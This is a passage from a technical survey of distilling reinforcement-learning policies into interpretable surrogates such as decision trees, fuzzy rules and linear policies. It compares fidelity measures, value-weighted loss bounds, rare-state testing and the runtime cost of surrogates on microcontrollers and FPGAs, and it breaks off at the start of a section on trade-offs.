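Dahlin and colleagues used a grid instead of either set of states. For cart-pole, they took ten values of each of the four inputs, which gives 10,000 states, and weighted each state equally. They note that good controllers probably never reach many of these states, which may be why agreement did not track return for some of their trees. The grid also leaves out states that do occur, because it limits the cart's velocity to 0.05 in either direction and a single push changes that velocity by about 0.2.

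How an engineer sets aside test states also affects measured fidelity. In a car-racing task, Dahlin and colleagues recorded ten episodes per track, all from the same starting point, and randomly split the frames into 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing. Most test frames were therefore nearly identical to a training frame, and trees of depth 16 or more reached almost perfect agreement with the teacher. These trees also drove as well as the teacher, but on the same track they were trained on. Setting aside whole episodes, or a whole track, would be a harder test.

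Even a fair score of 99 per cent is difficult to translate into behaviour. If disagreements were independent, the chance of completing a 500-step cart-pole episode without one would be

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7 per cent. But they are not independent. States 20 milliseconds apart are almost the same, so a leaf with the wrong action tends to give it several times in a row. If the surrogate is in control, each mistake can also take it further from its training examples, where it makes more. At 99 per cent agreement there are five disagreements per episode on average. If every episode has exactly five, none is free of them. If they all fall in one episode out of a hundred, the other 99 are clean. An engineer who wants to know which is the case has to count the episodes without a disagreement as well. (The same clustering determines whether a parallel monitor raises scattered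 alarms or one long one.)

### Mean squared error and the fuzzy-rule study

Two continuous actions are almost never exactly equal, so researchers usually measure the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \in D} \left\lVert \pi_S(s) - \pi_T(s) \right\rVert^2$$

Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large errors more weight, so one error of 0.5 adds as much as 25 errors of 0.1. The average still doesn't show where the errors occur. A surrogate that is slightly off everywhere can have the same score as one that is exact in flight and badly wrong at touchdown.

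In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) report several measures for the same surrogates. They use a version of Lunar Lander with eight inputs and two thrusts, each between −1 and 1. They recorded 5,000 state-action pairs from a PPO teacher, kept a fifth for testing and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

A fuzzy rule can apply to a state partially. The method groups similar states into clusters and makes one rule per cluster, each with a linear formula for the thrusts. A rule has more weight the closer the state is to the centre of its cluster, and the surrogate outputs the weighted average of the formulas. "Triangular" weights fall to zero beyond a certain distance from the centre, while "Gaussian" weights keep shrinking but never reach zero.

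| Surrogate | Matching actions | MSE | Trajectory distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 16 leaves | 60.1% | 0.0074 | 1.32 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, triangular | 81.5% | 0.0053 | 1.05 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, Gaussian | 81.4% | 0.0037 | 0.87 |
| 8 fuzzy rules, triangular | 95.8% | 0.0012 | not given |
| 4 fuzzy rules, triangular | 97.8% | 0.0007 | not given |
| Small neural network | 96.8% | 0.0016 | 0.55 |

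The main claim is that the 16 triangular rules lead the tree by 21 points in the share of matching thrusts. That lead depends on how close two thrusts must be to count as matching, which Araballi and colleagues do not state. The typical error, taken as the square root of the MSE, is about 0.086 for the tree and 0.073 for the rules. This difference is small on a scale from −1 to 1, and a looser or stricter tolerance might shrink the lead considerably. The Gaussian rules have a clearly lower error than the triangular ones but the same share of matches, so the two measures rank the surrogates differently.

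The comparison also favours the rules because they have more parameters. Sixteen leaves hold 32 thrust values, whereas sixteen rules hold 288 coefficients, plus the numbers that define the clusters. Four rules copy the teacher better than sixteen do, and better than the small neural network that Araballi and colleagues treat as the upper limit. They suggest that too many rules break up the teacher's few modes of flight and fit noise.

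The scores also apply only to the fitted rules, so an overseer who relied on the printed versions would have no fidelity score for them. The fitted rules contain formulas, but the printed examples give a fixed pair of thrusts, such as 0.36 for the main engine and 0.71 for the side thruster. Another printed rule has a side thrust of −1.74, which is outside the permitted range, and the paper describes both +0.71 and −1.74 as corrections to the right.

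The last column compares whole flights. Araballi and colleagues started the teacher and the surrogate from the same ten states and compared the runs with dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences by stretching time wherever one lags and then adds up the remaining differences. This is closer to what an operator would see than a state-by-state error. However, the stretching means that the measure doesn't penalize delays, and a lander that brakes half a second late may crash. The paper gives no returns for the surrogates, so a reader can't tell how many landed.

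### The ratio of returns

If $G(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy over many episodes, the ratio of returns is

$$\frac{G(\pi_S)}{G(\pi_T)}$$

Each policy runs on its own, so the ratio of the surrogate's return to the teacher's reflects the surrogate's accumulated mistakes. The ratio is misleading when returns are negative, because a worse surrogate gets a higher ratio. In Mountain Car, every step subtracts a point. Dahlin and colleagues' teacher averages −154, so a slower surrogate averaging −170 would have a ratio of 110 per cent.

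The ratio can also be higher or lower than agreement would suggest. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) fitted surrogates to Atari teachers using only states on the boundary between two actions (36 for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner). One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its teacher in 82.9 per cent of states but scored poorly. A tree for Road Runner agreed in only 54.7 per cent but scored slightly higher than its teacher. In Dahlin and colleagues' car-racing task, by contrast, surrogates with up to about 60 per cent agreement could hardly drive. No level of agreement guarantees a good return across tasks, because return depends on which states the surrogate gets wrong.

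A surrogate can match its teacher's return yet behave differently in a way that matters to whoever maintains the machine. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* trained a pole-balancing tree with a maximum depth of seven on data from a teacher. The researchers added random noise to the teacher's actions so that the data would include recoveries from near-failures. They also gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that a single test could account for where the pole was heading. Like the teacher, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, so the ratio of their returns is 100 per cent.

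The tree's fixed force levels leave the pole in a limit cycle, rocking about the upright position without settling or swinging wider. The tree earns a reward of one point per step however roughly it balances the pole, but on a real machine the abrupt switching of the force could wear out the motor. The researchers therefore also consider how often the force changes sign and how far the pole strays. They report a swing of about 0.5 radians to either side, which can't be right because an episode ends when the pole passes 0.2095 radians. They also say that the bounded swing mathematically proves stability, but fifty simulated episodes cannot prove that.

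### Weighting each disagreement by its cost

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* contains a constructed example in which the surrogate that agrees more often with the teacher is the worse one. With numbers filled in, the task is a corridor of 199 squares, numbered from −99 on the left to 99 on the right. The episode starts on square 0 and lasts at most 300 steps. Taking a trapdoor on square −98 earns 300 points, reaching the right-hand end earns 299.5, and reaching the left-hand end earns nothing. The teacher walks left to square −98 and takes the trapdoor. One surrogate always moves left, and the other always moves right.

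| Surrogate | Agreement in its own states | Return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 99% | 0 | 300 |
| Always right | 1% | 299.5 | 0.5 |

The surrogate that always moves left visits 100 squares and differs from the teacher on only one, the square with the trapdoor. The other surrogate differs on 99 of its 100 squares, because the teacher would turn back on every one except the last, but it loses just half a point. Testing on the teacher's states ranks the two in the same misleading order, with 99 per cent agreement for the first and zero for the second.

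The value-weighted loss corrects this by charging for each action what it costs:

$$\ell(s,\pi_S) = V^{\pi_T}(s) - Q^{\pi_T}(s,\pi_S(s))$$

The first term is the reward the teacher would collect from state $s$. The second is the reward it would collect if the surrogate chose one action and the teacher then took over. (VIPER's sampling weight, from the previous section, uses the worst available action instead of the surrogate's.) Moving left loses no reward until the trapdoor, where it loses 300. Moving right also loses none at first, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the prize in time. Only the step onto the last square makes that impossible, and it loses 0.5.

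In both cases the charges add up to the return lost, and the paper proves that they always do:

$$G(\pi_T) - G(\pi_S) = T\,\bar{\ell}(\pi_S)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss per step in the surrogate's own episodes. The teacher's prospects at the start are worth $G(\pi_T)$. Each action by the surrogate either preserves the return still within reach or reduces it, and whatever is left at the end is the surrogate's return. The equation needs exact Q-values, though. A trained network has only estimates, which are likely to be worst in states it has rarely visited.

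The same idea improves on DAgger's guarantee. With enough rounds, the best surrogate from the weighted method satisfies

$$G(\pi_T) - G(\hat{\pi}) \le T\epsilon_w + \tilde{O}(1)$$

while the corresponding limit for DAgger is $uT\epsilon + \tilde{O}(1)$. The last term in each is a remainder that hardly grows with $T$. In DAgger's limit, $\epsilon$ is the plain rate of disagreement, and the factor $u$ charges every disagreement at the price of the worst possible mistake anywhere in the task. In the weighted limit, $\epsilon_w$ already contains the price of the worst action in each particular state, so $u$ disappears.

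With the invented cart-pole values from the previous section, a wrong push loses 2 points when the pole is upright and 396 when it is about to fall. Suppose a surrogate disagrees in 1 per cent of 500 steps, always when the pole is nearly upright. DAgger's limit on the loss is 396 × 500 × 0.01 = 1,980 points, which is useless because an episode is worth 500. The weighted limit is 500 × 0.01 × 2 = 10 points. If the same disagreements all happened when the pole was about to fall, the weighted limit would also be 1,980 points.

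Neither limit gives a guarantee for a real tree. The weighted proof needs a number of rounds that grows with the square of $T$ and the square of the largest weight. For these values, that is tens of billions of rounds, ignoring constants, while VIPER used 80 for Pong. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why weighting helps.

An engineer who has only the teacher's states can use a mirror image of this equation. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* expresses the return lost as

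$$G(\pi_T) - G(\pi_S) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_T}\left[Q^{\pi_S}(s,\pi_T(s)) - V^{\pi_S}(s)\right]$$

where $d_T$ weights states by how often the teacher visits them, with later visits counting for less, and the returns are discounted too. Each disagreement now costs what the surrogate would gain by taking the teacher's action once and then carrying on in its own way. The states come from the teacher, but the Q-values belong to the surrogate, so somebody still has to run it or have an exact model of the environment.

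The paper had such a model for a key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states. In that puzzle, a limit on the difference in return built from these losses was typically about 13,700 times tighter than one based on agreement alone. The looser limit is $2R_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\epsilon$ is the disagreement rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, this equals $20{,}000\,R_{\max}\epsilon$. The returns of two policies can never differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the looser limit is informative only above 99 per cent agreement.

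### Linear policies with a guarantee

Dispoto and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a surrogate that computes one weighted sum of the inputs per action and prefers the action with the highest sum. Their guarantee is

$$G(\pi_S) - G(\pi_T) \ge \bar{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\left\lVert \pi_S - \pi_T \right\rVert_\infty^2$$

$\bar{A}$ is the gain, usually negative, from the surrogate's choices in states the teacher visits, measured with the teacher's Q-values. The second term accounts for the surrogate leaving those states and depends on the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state.

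With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is 495,000. If the probabilities differ by a total of 0.01 in one state, the guarantee allows a loss of nearly 50 points, although the whole return can't exceed 100 when rewards are at most 1 per step. One outright disagreement makes the guarantee meaningless. The training method, EXPLAIN, also doesn't calculate the guaranteed limit. It improves the first term while keeping the squared differences in the recorded states small, and the engineer sets the balance by hand. The mathematics is therefore a sensible basis for a training goal, but it provides no useful guarantee about the resulting surrogate's return.

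Dispoto and colleagues tested EXPLAIN with three, five and ten recorded episodes of the pole-balancing task with duplicate forces, using six random seeds. Adding a term for the return lost by each choice gave higher and less variable returns on average than plain cloning, as expected when many disagreements do no harm. On a version of Mountain Car with 50 force levels, cloning alone was good enough. EXPLAIN has the practical advantage of learning from a fixed recording, without a DAgger loop, provided the recording includes Q-values. Its policies become harder to read as the number of actions grows. For example, a linear policy with 100 actions and four inputs has about 500 coefficients.

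### Rare and dangerous states

The averages above give little weight to rare situations, which may matter most to an overseer. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in 100,000 steps. To show with 95 per cent confidence that agreement in that situation exceeds 99 per cent, an engineer needs about 300 independent cases with no disagreement, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. Collecting them would take about 30 million steps, which is a week of continuous cart-pole or almost a year for a machine that makes one decision per second.

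She therefore has to produce such states deliberately. Adding random noise to the teacher's actions, as in the pole-balancing study, reaches states just off the usual path. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) describes a more directed approach, an evolutionary search. The search runs the policy from a population of starting states and scores each run by the variety of states it covers, its difference from earlier runs, and the policy's confidence in its actions. It then mutates and recombines the best starting states. Altmann and colleagues use this to show people how a single policy behaves in edge cases. An engineer could instead score each run by the surrogate's value-weighted loss, so that the search looks for the disagreements that lose the most value. Finding none would be encouraging, but the search could still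 have missed one.

With a small tree and an exact model of the environment, a solver can check every state. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* did this for a simplified Pong with a single paddle. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and, like the network, played perfectly over 50 test games. But the solver found a losing case. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The network did not fail in that case, so distillation had introduced a fault that the ratio of returns did not reveal. The researchers added one test to the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses. The whole check took less than five seconds. The proof does not establish that the network is safe.

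A surrogate's purpose also determines what counts as a good score in rare states, where the teacher may have had little training and may choose badly. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* includes a stage that edits the extracted rules and keeps an edit only if the return rises, which can change actions in states the teacher hardly ever visits. When the researchers cut the teachers' training short, the edited rules achieved higher returns than the teacher in all fifteen runs. That is an advantage if the surrogate will replace the teacher, but a monitor or an explanation should reproduce the teacher's bad choices, because those are what an overseer most needs to know about. Agreement averaged over the teacher's states would be nearly the same for a surrogate that reproduces those choices and one that corrects them, so the overseer would need to list the dangerous situations in advance and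 ask for a separate score in each.

### Same actions, different inputs

A surrogate can also match the teacher's actions while using different inputs. In normal balancing the cart moves to stay under the pole, so the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity are closely linked in the teacher's log. A tree fitted to that log might test the cart's velocity where the teacher uses the pole's angular velocity. Agreement stays high until something breaks the link, such as somebody bumping the cart. A surrogate may also ignore an input that the teacher uses. The three-line cart-pole tree never reads the cart's position, yet near the centre of the track it could match a teacher that does. At 2.3 units from the centre, that teacher might push the cart back while the tree lets it run off the end.

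In a trading experiment by Dispoto and colleagues, it is hard to tell whether the surrogate captured its teacher's strategy. The teacher, a large ensemble of trees, bought or sold one unit of a financial instrument at each step, and its importance scores were high for most of its inputs. The linear surrogate performed satisfactorily by comparison, and its weights amounted to a simple rule: buy when the volume of offers to buy at the best price exceeds the volume of offers to sell, and sell in the opposite case. Dispoto and colleagues take this rule as insight into the teacher's strategy. But the surrogate could have earned similar profits if the fitting had found a different strategy that happens to work in that market. The teacher's high importance scores for most inputs are some evidence of this, although such scores can also spread over several inputs that carry the same information.

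One check is to compare which inputs matter to the teacher and to the surrogate. Qian and Zhao calculated Shapley values, which credit each input with a share of the teacher's decision. For one Ms. Pac-Man teacher, they found that the twelfth of 16 inputs contributed most, and the surrogate tree tests that input first. This match is reassuring but not conclusive, because their calculation fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. An input the teacher ignores can therefore still get credit if it is correlated with one it uses.

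A more direct test is to change one input, hold the others fixed, and give the altered state to both policies. If moving the cart from 0 to 2.3 units changes the teacher's push but not the tree's, the tree has left out the teacher's response to that change in position. As with ORCAID's noisy samples, some altered states may be physically impossible, so the engineer has to choose changes that could happen, such as a bumped cart or a faulty sensor.

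## What a surrogate costs to run

A surrogate usually needs far less arithmetic than its teacher, and engineers often cite speed as a reason to want one. Whether the saving matters depends on how long the machine can wait for each decision and how much of that time is spent on tasks other than running the policy.

### Counting operations

The simplest estimate counts the arithmetic in one decision. On cart-pole, a decision tree of depth five makes at most five comparisons. An oblique tree of the same depth weights all four inputs at each of its five splits, which adds 20 multiplications. A linear policy that computes a score for each of the two pushes needs eight. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units needs

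$$4 \times 64 + 64 \times 64 + 64 \times 2 = 4{,}480$$

multiply-adds, each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Suppose a processor does a billion of any of these operations per second:

| Policy | Operations | Time | Share of the 20 ms control period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, depth 5 | 5 comparisons | 5 ns | 0.00003% |
| Linear policy | 8 multiplications, 1 comparison | 9 ns | 0.00005% |
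| Oblique tree, depth 5 | 20 multiplications, 5 comparisons | 25 ns | 0.0001% |
| Network, two layers of 64 | 4,480 multiply-adds | 4.5 µs | 0.02% |

The tree is about 900 times faster than the network, but it saves only 4.5 microseconds of each 20-millisecond control period, and the controller would spend that time waiting for the next observation. The 38,531-parameter network of Dahlin and colleagues would take about 39 microseconds, or 0.2 per cent of the period. A network would need two hidden layers of nearly 4,500 units each to use the whole period.

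### From operations to clock cycles

A billion operations per second is modest for a laptop, but the cheap chips inside many machines are much slower. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) timed small networks on a 128 MHz microcontroller, a single chip that combines a simple processor with a little memory. Their largest cart-pole network has two hidden layers of 32 units and one output, so each run takes 1,184 multiply-adds. A run lasts 219 microseconds, which is 5.4 million multiply-adds per second, about 185 times slower than the assumed billion per second.

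Part of the reason is that the multiply-add count doesn't include the hyperbolic tangent that every hidden unit applies to its sum. From the network with two units per layer to the one with 16, multiply-adds grow 24-fold, but latency grows only eightfold, the same factor as the number of hidden units. In small networks, then, computing the hyperbolic tangents probably takes longer than the multiplications.

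Cart-pole still leaves enough time to run the larger network. *How to Train your Quadrotor*, a 2020 drone study, reports that a network of this size, with two hidden layers of 64 units, ran about 730 times per second on a 216 MHz microcontroller. That is 1.4 milliseconds per decision, or 7 per cent of cart-pole's control period.

Trees also take longer than the count suggests. A processor starts work on the next instructions before it knows the outcome of a test. If the outcome sends it to another part of the program, it discards that work and fetches different instructions, sometimes from slower memory. Hölscher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WCDT*, estimate the longest time that a path through a tree can take as

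$$\sigma + \delta d + \gamma t$$

where $d$ is the number of tests on the path and $t$ is the number of tests that cause such a jump. They found the three constants by running a timing-analysis program on artificial trees. With their constants for trees of depth four, a path with five tests and five jumps takes

$$226 + 28.8 \times 5 + 3.5 \times 5 \approx 388$$

units, presumably clock cycles. More than half of this is a fixed cost that does not depend on the number of tests. At 128 MHz, 388 cycles last 3 microseconds, compared with 5 nanoseconds in the table above. The tree would still be about 70 times faster than the 32-unit network of Cao and colleagues, although this sets a calculated limit for an idealised processor against a measurement on a real one.

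Extra depth adds little to the running time. With the constants for depth 18, the slowest path takes about 920 cycles, or 7 microseconds at 128 MHz. Those constants come from an artificial tree with 4,880 paths, about as many as the 9,757-node HalfCheetah tree has leaves. A short running time is therefore weak evidence that a tree is readable.

Memory may be a tighter limit for such a tree. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory, and wait much longer for anything outside it. *Runtime Optimizations for Prediction with Tree-Based Models* (2012) explains that data typically enter the cache in blocks of 64 bytes, so reading neighbouring addresses is fast. A program that walks down a large tree tends to jump between distant addresses, and *Forest Packing* (2018) found that cache hits and misses dominated the running time of large collections of trees. A depth-five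 tree avoids this problem because it has at most 31 tests, which fit into four blocks at eight bytes per test. At the same size per node, the HalfCheetah tree would occupy about 78 kilobytes, while the 64-unit cart-pole network needs about 18. The two models perform different tasks, but the comparison shows that a readable type of model can take up more memory than a useful network.

### Worst-case latency

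To guarantee that a controller meets its deadline, an engineer needs to know its longest possible latency. The average may be much lower, especially for a tree, whose latency depends on the state. By the formula for depth 18, a leaf directly below the root takes at most about 270 cycles, while the deepest takes 920. If the system spends 99 per cent of its time in the shallow leaf, the average is below 280 cycles, but the engineer still has to reserve 920. The long paths may also belong to unusual situations, in which a late action could do the most harm.

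Most methods for speeding up trees reduce the average runtime by arranging the nodes in memory so that the most frequent paths cause few cache misses. This doesn't speed up rare, slow paths. Hölscher and colleagues instead swap the two outcomes of selected tests so that the slowest path contains fewer jumps. The tree makes the same decisions, and its calculated worst-case runtime falls by up to 17 per cent.

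A network of fixed size performs the same operations in every state. Cao and colleagues timed each of their policies 1,000 times and found that the standard deviation stayed below 25 nanoseconds, or about three clock cycles. Their networks' timing is therefore more predictable than an unbalanced tree's, though padding the tree to the same depth everywhere would reduce the difference.

Run time on larger processors is harder to estimate with either kind of model. Many of these processors predict the outcome of a test in advance, and *On Conditional Branches in Optimal Decision Trees* describes the penalty for a wrong prediction, so two paths with the same number of tests can take different times. Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024), in *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware*, add that the layers of software and caching on an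 ordinary computer can cause occasional, unpredictable delays. A policy that takes 5 microseconds on average may then occasionally miss a 20-microsecond deadline, though the same delay would go unnoticed on a cart-pole with 20 milliseconds to spare.

### Parallel hardware

Some chips can do thousands of operations at once, which helps networks more than trees. All 64 units in a layer can compute their sums at the same time, because no sum depends on another. A program that walks down a tree has to finish each test before it can select the next one.

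Lin, Sinha and Zhang (2020), in *Hard-ODT*, built trees on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire for a particular task. They gave each level of the tree its own memory, so a new input can enter at the top while earlier inputs are still moving down. This increases the number of decisions per second, but each input must still pass through every level. The design therefore suits a stream of independent inputs better than it suits a controller that receives one observation at a time.

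A processor can evaluate a very small tree without running its tests in sequence. *Yggdrasil Decision Forests* (2022) mentions a method that does this efficiently on a 64-bit processor, but only for trees of up to 64 nodes. Most trees that a person could read in full are around that size.

### The cost of readable inputs

Every estimate so far excludes the time needed to get the inputs into memory. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) reports separate times for the policy and the whole control loop on a drone. The policy is a network with 15 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and four outputs. It runs in 93.4 microseconds, and the whole loop, which includes preparing the inputs and outputs, takes 137.6. Even if a surrogate replaced the network and took no time, the loop would still take about 44 microseconds, so it could run at most about three times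 as fast.

Camera images take far longer to process. *HyperPPO* (2023) describes a drone whose depth camera delivered 30 images per second, but whose onboard network processed only 25. That network took 40 milliseconds per decision, about 400 times as long as the PX4 network, even though it ran on a much more powerful computer.

A surrogate tree for such a drone would need inputs that people can understand, such as the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. A separate component, usually another neural network, has to extract these from the image at every step. If the extraction took 40 milliseconds, choosing a 5-nanosecond tree over a 4.5-microsecond network would change the total by about 0.01 per cent. The surrogate might even be slower than its teacher, because the teacher can go straight from the image to an action without identifying any objects. The Pong tree distilled with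 VIPER also depends on a program that finds the ball and paddle on the screen, which its node count leaves out.

Some readable inputs take almost no computation to extract. The pole-balancing tree that received the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity needed one extra multiplication. Because extraction time varies between inputs, an engineer should measure latency from the sensor reading to the action, including extraction.

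### How much time controllers have

The time available for each control step varies by a factor of about three million between fields. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) collects several limits from earlier work: 100 milliseconds for autonomous driving, a few milliseconds for the inner control loop of a robot arm or quadcopter, and 100 microseconds for controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor. Sensing and communication also have to fit within these limits. Power-grid operation is much slower, and Grid2Op, a widely used simulator for grid controllers, uses five-minute steps by default.

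The next table shows how much of each limit the 64-unit network would use, both at the assumed rate of a billion operations per second and at the speed measured on the drone's microcontroller.

| Use | Time available | At 4.5 µs per decision | At 1.4 ms per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle-beam feedback | about 3 µs | 150% | far too slow |
| Fusion plasma | 100 µs | 4.5% | 14 times too slow |
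| Robot arm or quadcopter | 3 ms | 0.15% | 46% |
| Cart-pole | 20 ms | 0.02% | 7% |
| Driving | 100 ms | 0.005% | 1.4% |
| Power grid | 5 minutes | negligible | 0.0005% |

The particle-beam figure comes from the Karlsruhe storage ring, where Scomparin and colleagues trained a policy to damp sideways oscillations of the beam. Electrons pass the sensor about 2.7 million times per second, and the policy has to react within a few microseconds. It takes the last eight beam positions as input and has one hidden layer of up to 16 units, so it performs at most 144 multiply-adds. The complete loop still takes 2.8 microseconds, around seven revolutions of the beam. The hardware starts a new decision at each revolution while earlier ones are in progress, which lets the decision latency exceed the control period, but the policy still has to steer a beam that has moved since it was measured.

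Some accelerator tasks are slower. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, notes that the Large Hadron Collider's orbit feedback runs at tens of hertz and that routine tuning allows seconds per correction. He puts the latency of ordinary neural-network software on a standard processor at milliseconds, much longer than a small network's arithmetic takes. General-purpose software is built to process many inputs at once and adds overhead to each single decision. Engineers can avoid most of this overhead by converting the network to plain C code, as Cao and colleagues did, but the conversion doesn't make the network any more readable.

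### Small networks on a microcontroller

A cheap chip needs a readable model only if neural policies have to be large. Cao and colleagues tested how small they can be by searching directly for small networks rather than shrinking a trained one. Their method makes random changes to the weights, runs each variant in simulation, and moves the weights towards the variants that earn more return and break fewer safety limits. It then tests the result on many random starting positions and disturbances, adds any failures to the training cases, and repeats. A policy passes if, with 99 per cent confidence, it fails in at most 1 per cent of simulated cases.

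For cart-pole, networks of all five sizes passed at both 50 and 100 decisions per second, including the smallest, which had two hidden layers of two units each. For the quadrotor, networks with two units per layer failed at both rates, and those with four failed at 50 decisions per second, unless the researchers added the network's output to that of a conventional linear controller. These are some of the costs on the 128 MHz chip for networks used without the linear controller. Flash is the memory that stores the program and the network's weights.

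| Task and hidden layers | Latency | Flash | Energy per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 2 and 2 units | 10 µs | 536 bytes | 0.25 µJ |
| Cart-pole, 8 and 8 | 40 µs | 1.0 kB | 0.50 µJ |
| Cart-pole, 32 and 32 | 219 µs | 5.6 kB | 2.88 µJ |
| Quadrotor, 8 and 8 | 52 µs | 1.5 kB | 0.66 µJ |
| Quadrotor, 32 and 32 | 256 µs | 7.1 kB | 3.61 µJ |

None of the forty policies needed more than 259 microseconds, 7.5 kilobytes or 3.67 microjoules. The slowest used 2.6 per cent of its control period, so a faster surrogate would only leave the chip idle for longer.

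A surrogate would not save much energy either. The chip draws about 0.68 milliwatts when idle and 0.81 milliwatts when it runs the 32-unit cart-pole network fifty times per second, so even a surrogate that used no energy would cut the total by only about 16 per cent. For the two-unit network, the saving would be under 2 per cent. In a real machine, the motors would use far more energy than the chip.

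Cao and colleagues measured runtime cost on a development board, but the physical cart-pole and quadrotor ran their policies on other, faster computers. There, the best plain network balanced the pole and flew the quadrotor through its waypoints. The version with the added linear controller had passed in simulation but crashed the quadrotor at both rates. Standard reinforcement learning rarely produced a small network that passed, so an engineer who already has a large teacher may have to train again with a different method. That training took one to four hours on a computing cluster for cart-pole, and sometimes more than ten for the quadrotor.

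### Controllers as circuits

The fastest control loops need hardware quicker than a microcontroller. In November 2025, Kresse and Lampert ran networks on a low-end FPGA by quantizing them, storing each weight as a small whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. Two or three bits per weight were enough on five simulated tasks. Training simulates this rounding so that the networks can adapt to it. Kresse and Lampert chose the smallest number of bits that kept the average return within one standard deviation of the full-precision average, then used the same rule to reduce the number of units and the precision of the inputs. Inputs often needed more bits than weights, probably because coarse rounding makes different sensor readings look the same.

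A month later Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, removed the multiplications altogether. Their policy first compares each input with a set of thresholds. The resulting yes-or-no values pass through two layers of small lookup tables, each of which combines six of them into one new value. To set an actuator, the circuit counts how many tables in a group give a "yes" and looks up the matching force. Here are the median returns of ten trained policies of each type, and the latencies of the circuits:

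| Task | Return: full precision / quantized / lookup tables | Latency, quantized | Latency, lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,800 / 1,900 / 3,100 | 0.2 µs | 0.03 µs |
| Ant | 5,600 / 4,700 / 5,700 | 2.3 µs | 0.02 µs |
| Humanoid | 6,200 / 6,000 / 6,100 | 15 µs | 0.02 µs |
| Walker2d | 5,000 / 4,700 / 5,000 | 162 µs | 0.03 µs |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 / 10,500 / 7,500 | 243 µs | 0.03 µs |

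The quantized Hopper network is the fastest of its type, but its median return is about a third below that of the full-precision network. It passed the selection rule because returns on Hopper vary so much between training runs that the permitted range was wide. Two of the quantized networks miss the 100-microsecond limit for fusion, though a larger FPGA could run more of their operations in parallel. The lookup tables are fast enough for every use listed in the earlier table, and they lose a lot of return only on HalfCheetah. The latencies for the quantized networks exclude the time needed to convert sensor readings into whole numbers, and all the returns come from simulation.

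The quantized networks use 0.07 to 80 microjoules per decision, and the lookup tables use one to two nanojoules. Each figure is the chip's estimated power divided by its maximum number of decisions per second. That maximum is 100 million for the lookup tables, but a cart-pole needs only fifty. The smaller lookup-table circuits draw about 0.1 watts at full speed, and an FPGA keeps drawing much of its power when idle, so the microcontroller would probably use less power at fifty decisions per second.

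The lookup-table circuits, which were trained without a teacher, are the fastest controllers here but are only partly readable. An engineer can see which inputs and thresholds a circuit uses, and Kresse and Lampert present this as an advantage over ordinary networks. However, the standard version has about 2,000 tables with 64 entries each, so nobody could work out by hand what it will do.

Some safety measures don't slow a circuit down. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) adds a repair patch to a lookup-table controller. The patch has as many processing stages as the circuit it corrects and runs in parallel with it, so it adds no latency.

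### When speed is a reason to use a surrogate

A surrogate can make a system faster only if it replaces its teacher. If it runs in parallel as a monitor, the system still has to run the teacher, and the surrogate adds its own running time and that of any object detection it needs.

A surrogate meant to replace a large network also has to compete with small networks. If a small network earns an adequate return, fits in memory and always finishes well within the control period, a faster surrogate brings no practical benefit. Small networks meet these conditions on a microcontroller for cart-pole and for the quadrotor of Cao and colleagues, and slower applications such as grid control leave even more time. An engineer can also distil a large teacher into a small network instead of a tree. In the Lunar Lander study of Araballi and colleagues, a small network copied the teacher much more closely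 than a 16-leaf tree did.

After either kind of distillation, the engineer would have to repeat any safety test that the teacher had already passed. Cao and colleagues warn that compressing a policy after training can change its actions unpredictably, and that statistical guarantees for the original no longer apply. She should therefore not make a copy just to save microseconds that the machine does not need.

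A tree may still be worth using for its speed when a decision must arrive within a few microseconds and the hardware, such as some network cards, cannot run a neural network in time. Anzalone suggests that at particle accelerators a single compact surrogate could meet the deadline and be readable to operators. He leaves open how closely it would match the teacher in the nonlinear conditions where reinforcement learning does better than conventional control.

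In most of the other applications here, readability is the only remaining reason to prefer a surrogate to a small network.

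## How fidelity, speed and readability trade off across model types

Engineers who want a readable surrogate need a way to tell whether a tree is easier to read than a small network. Studies with human readers are expensive, and each covers only a few models. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (March 2025), Kohler and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs no human participants. They distilled about 40,000 policies of four types and measured each policy's return, the time it needs to compute an action, and its size in bytes.

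### The candidates

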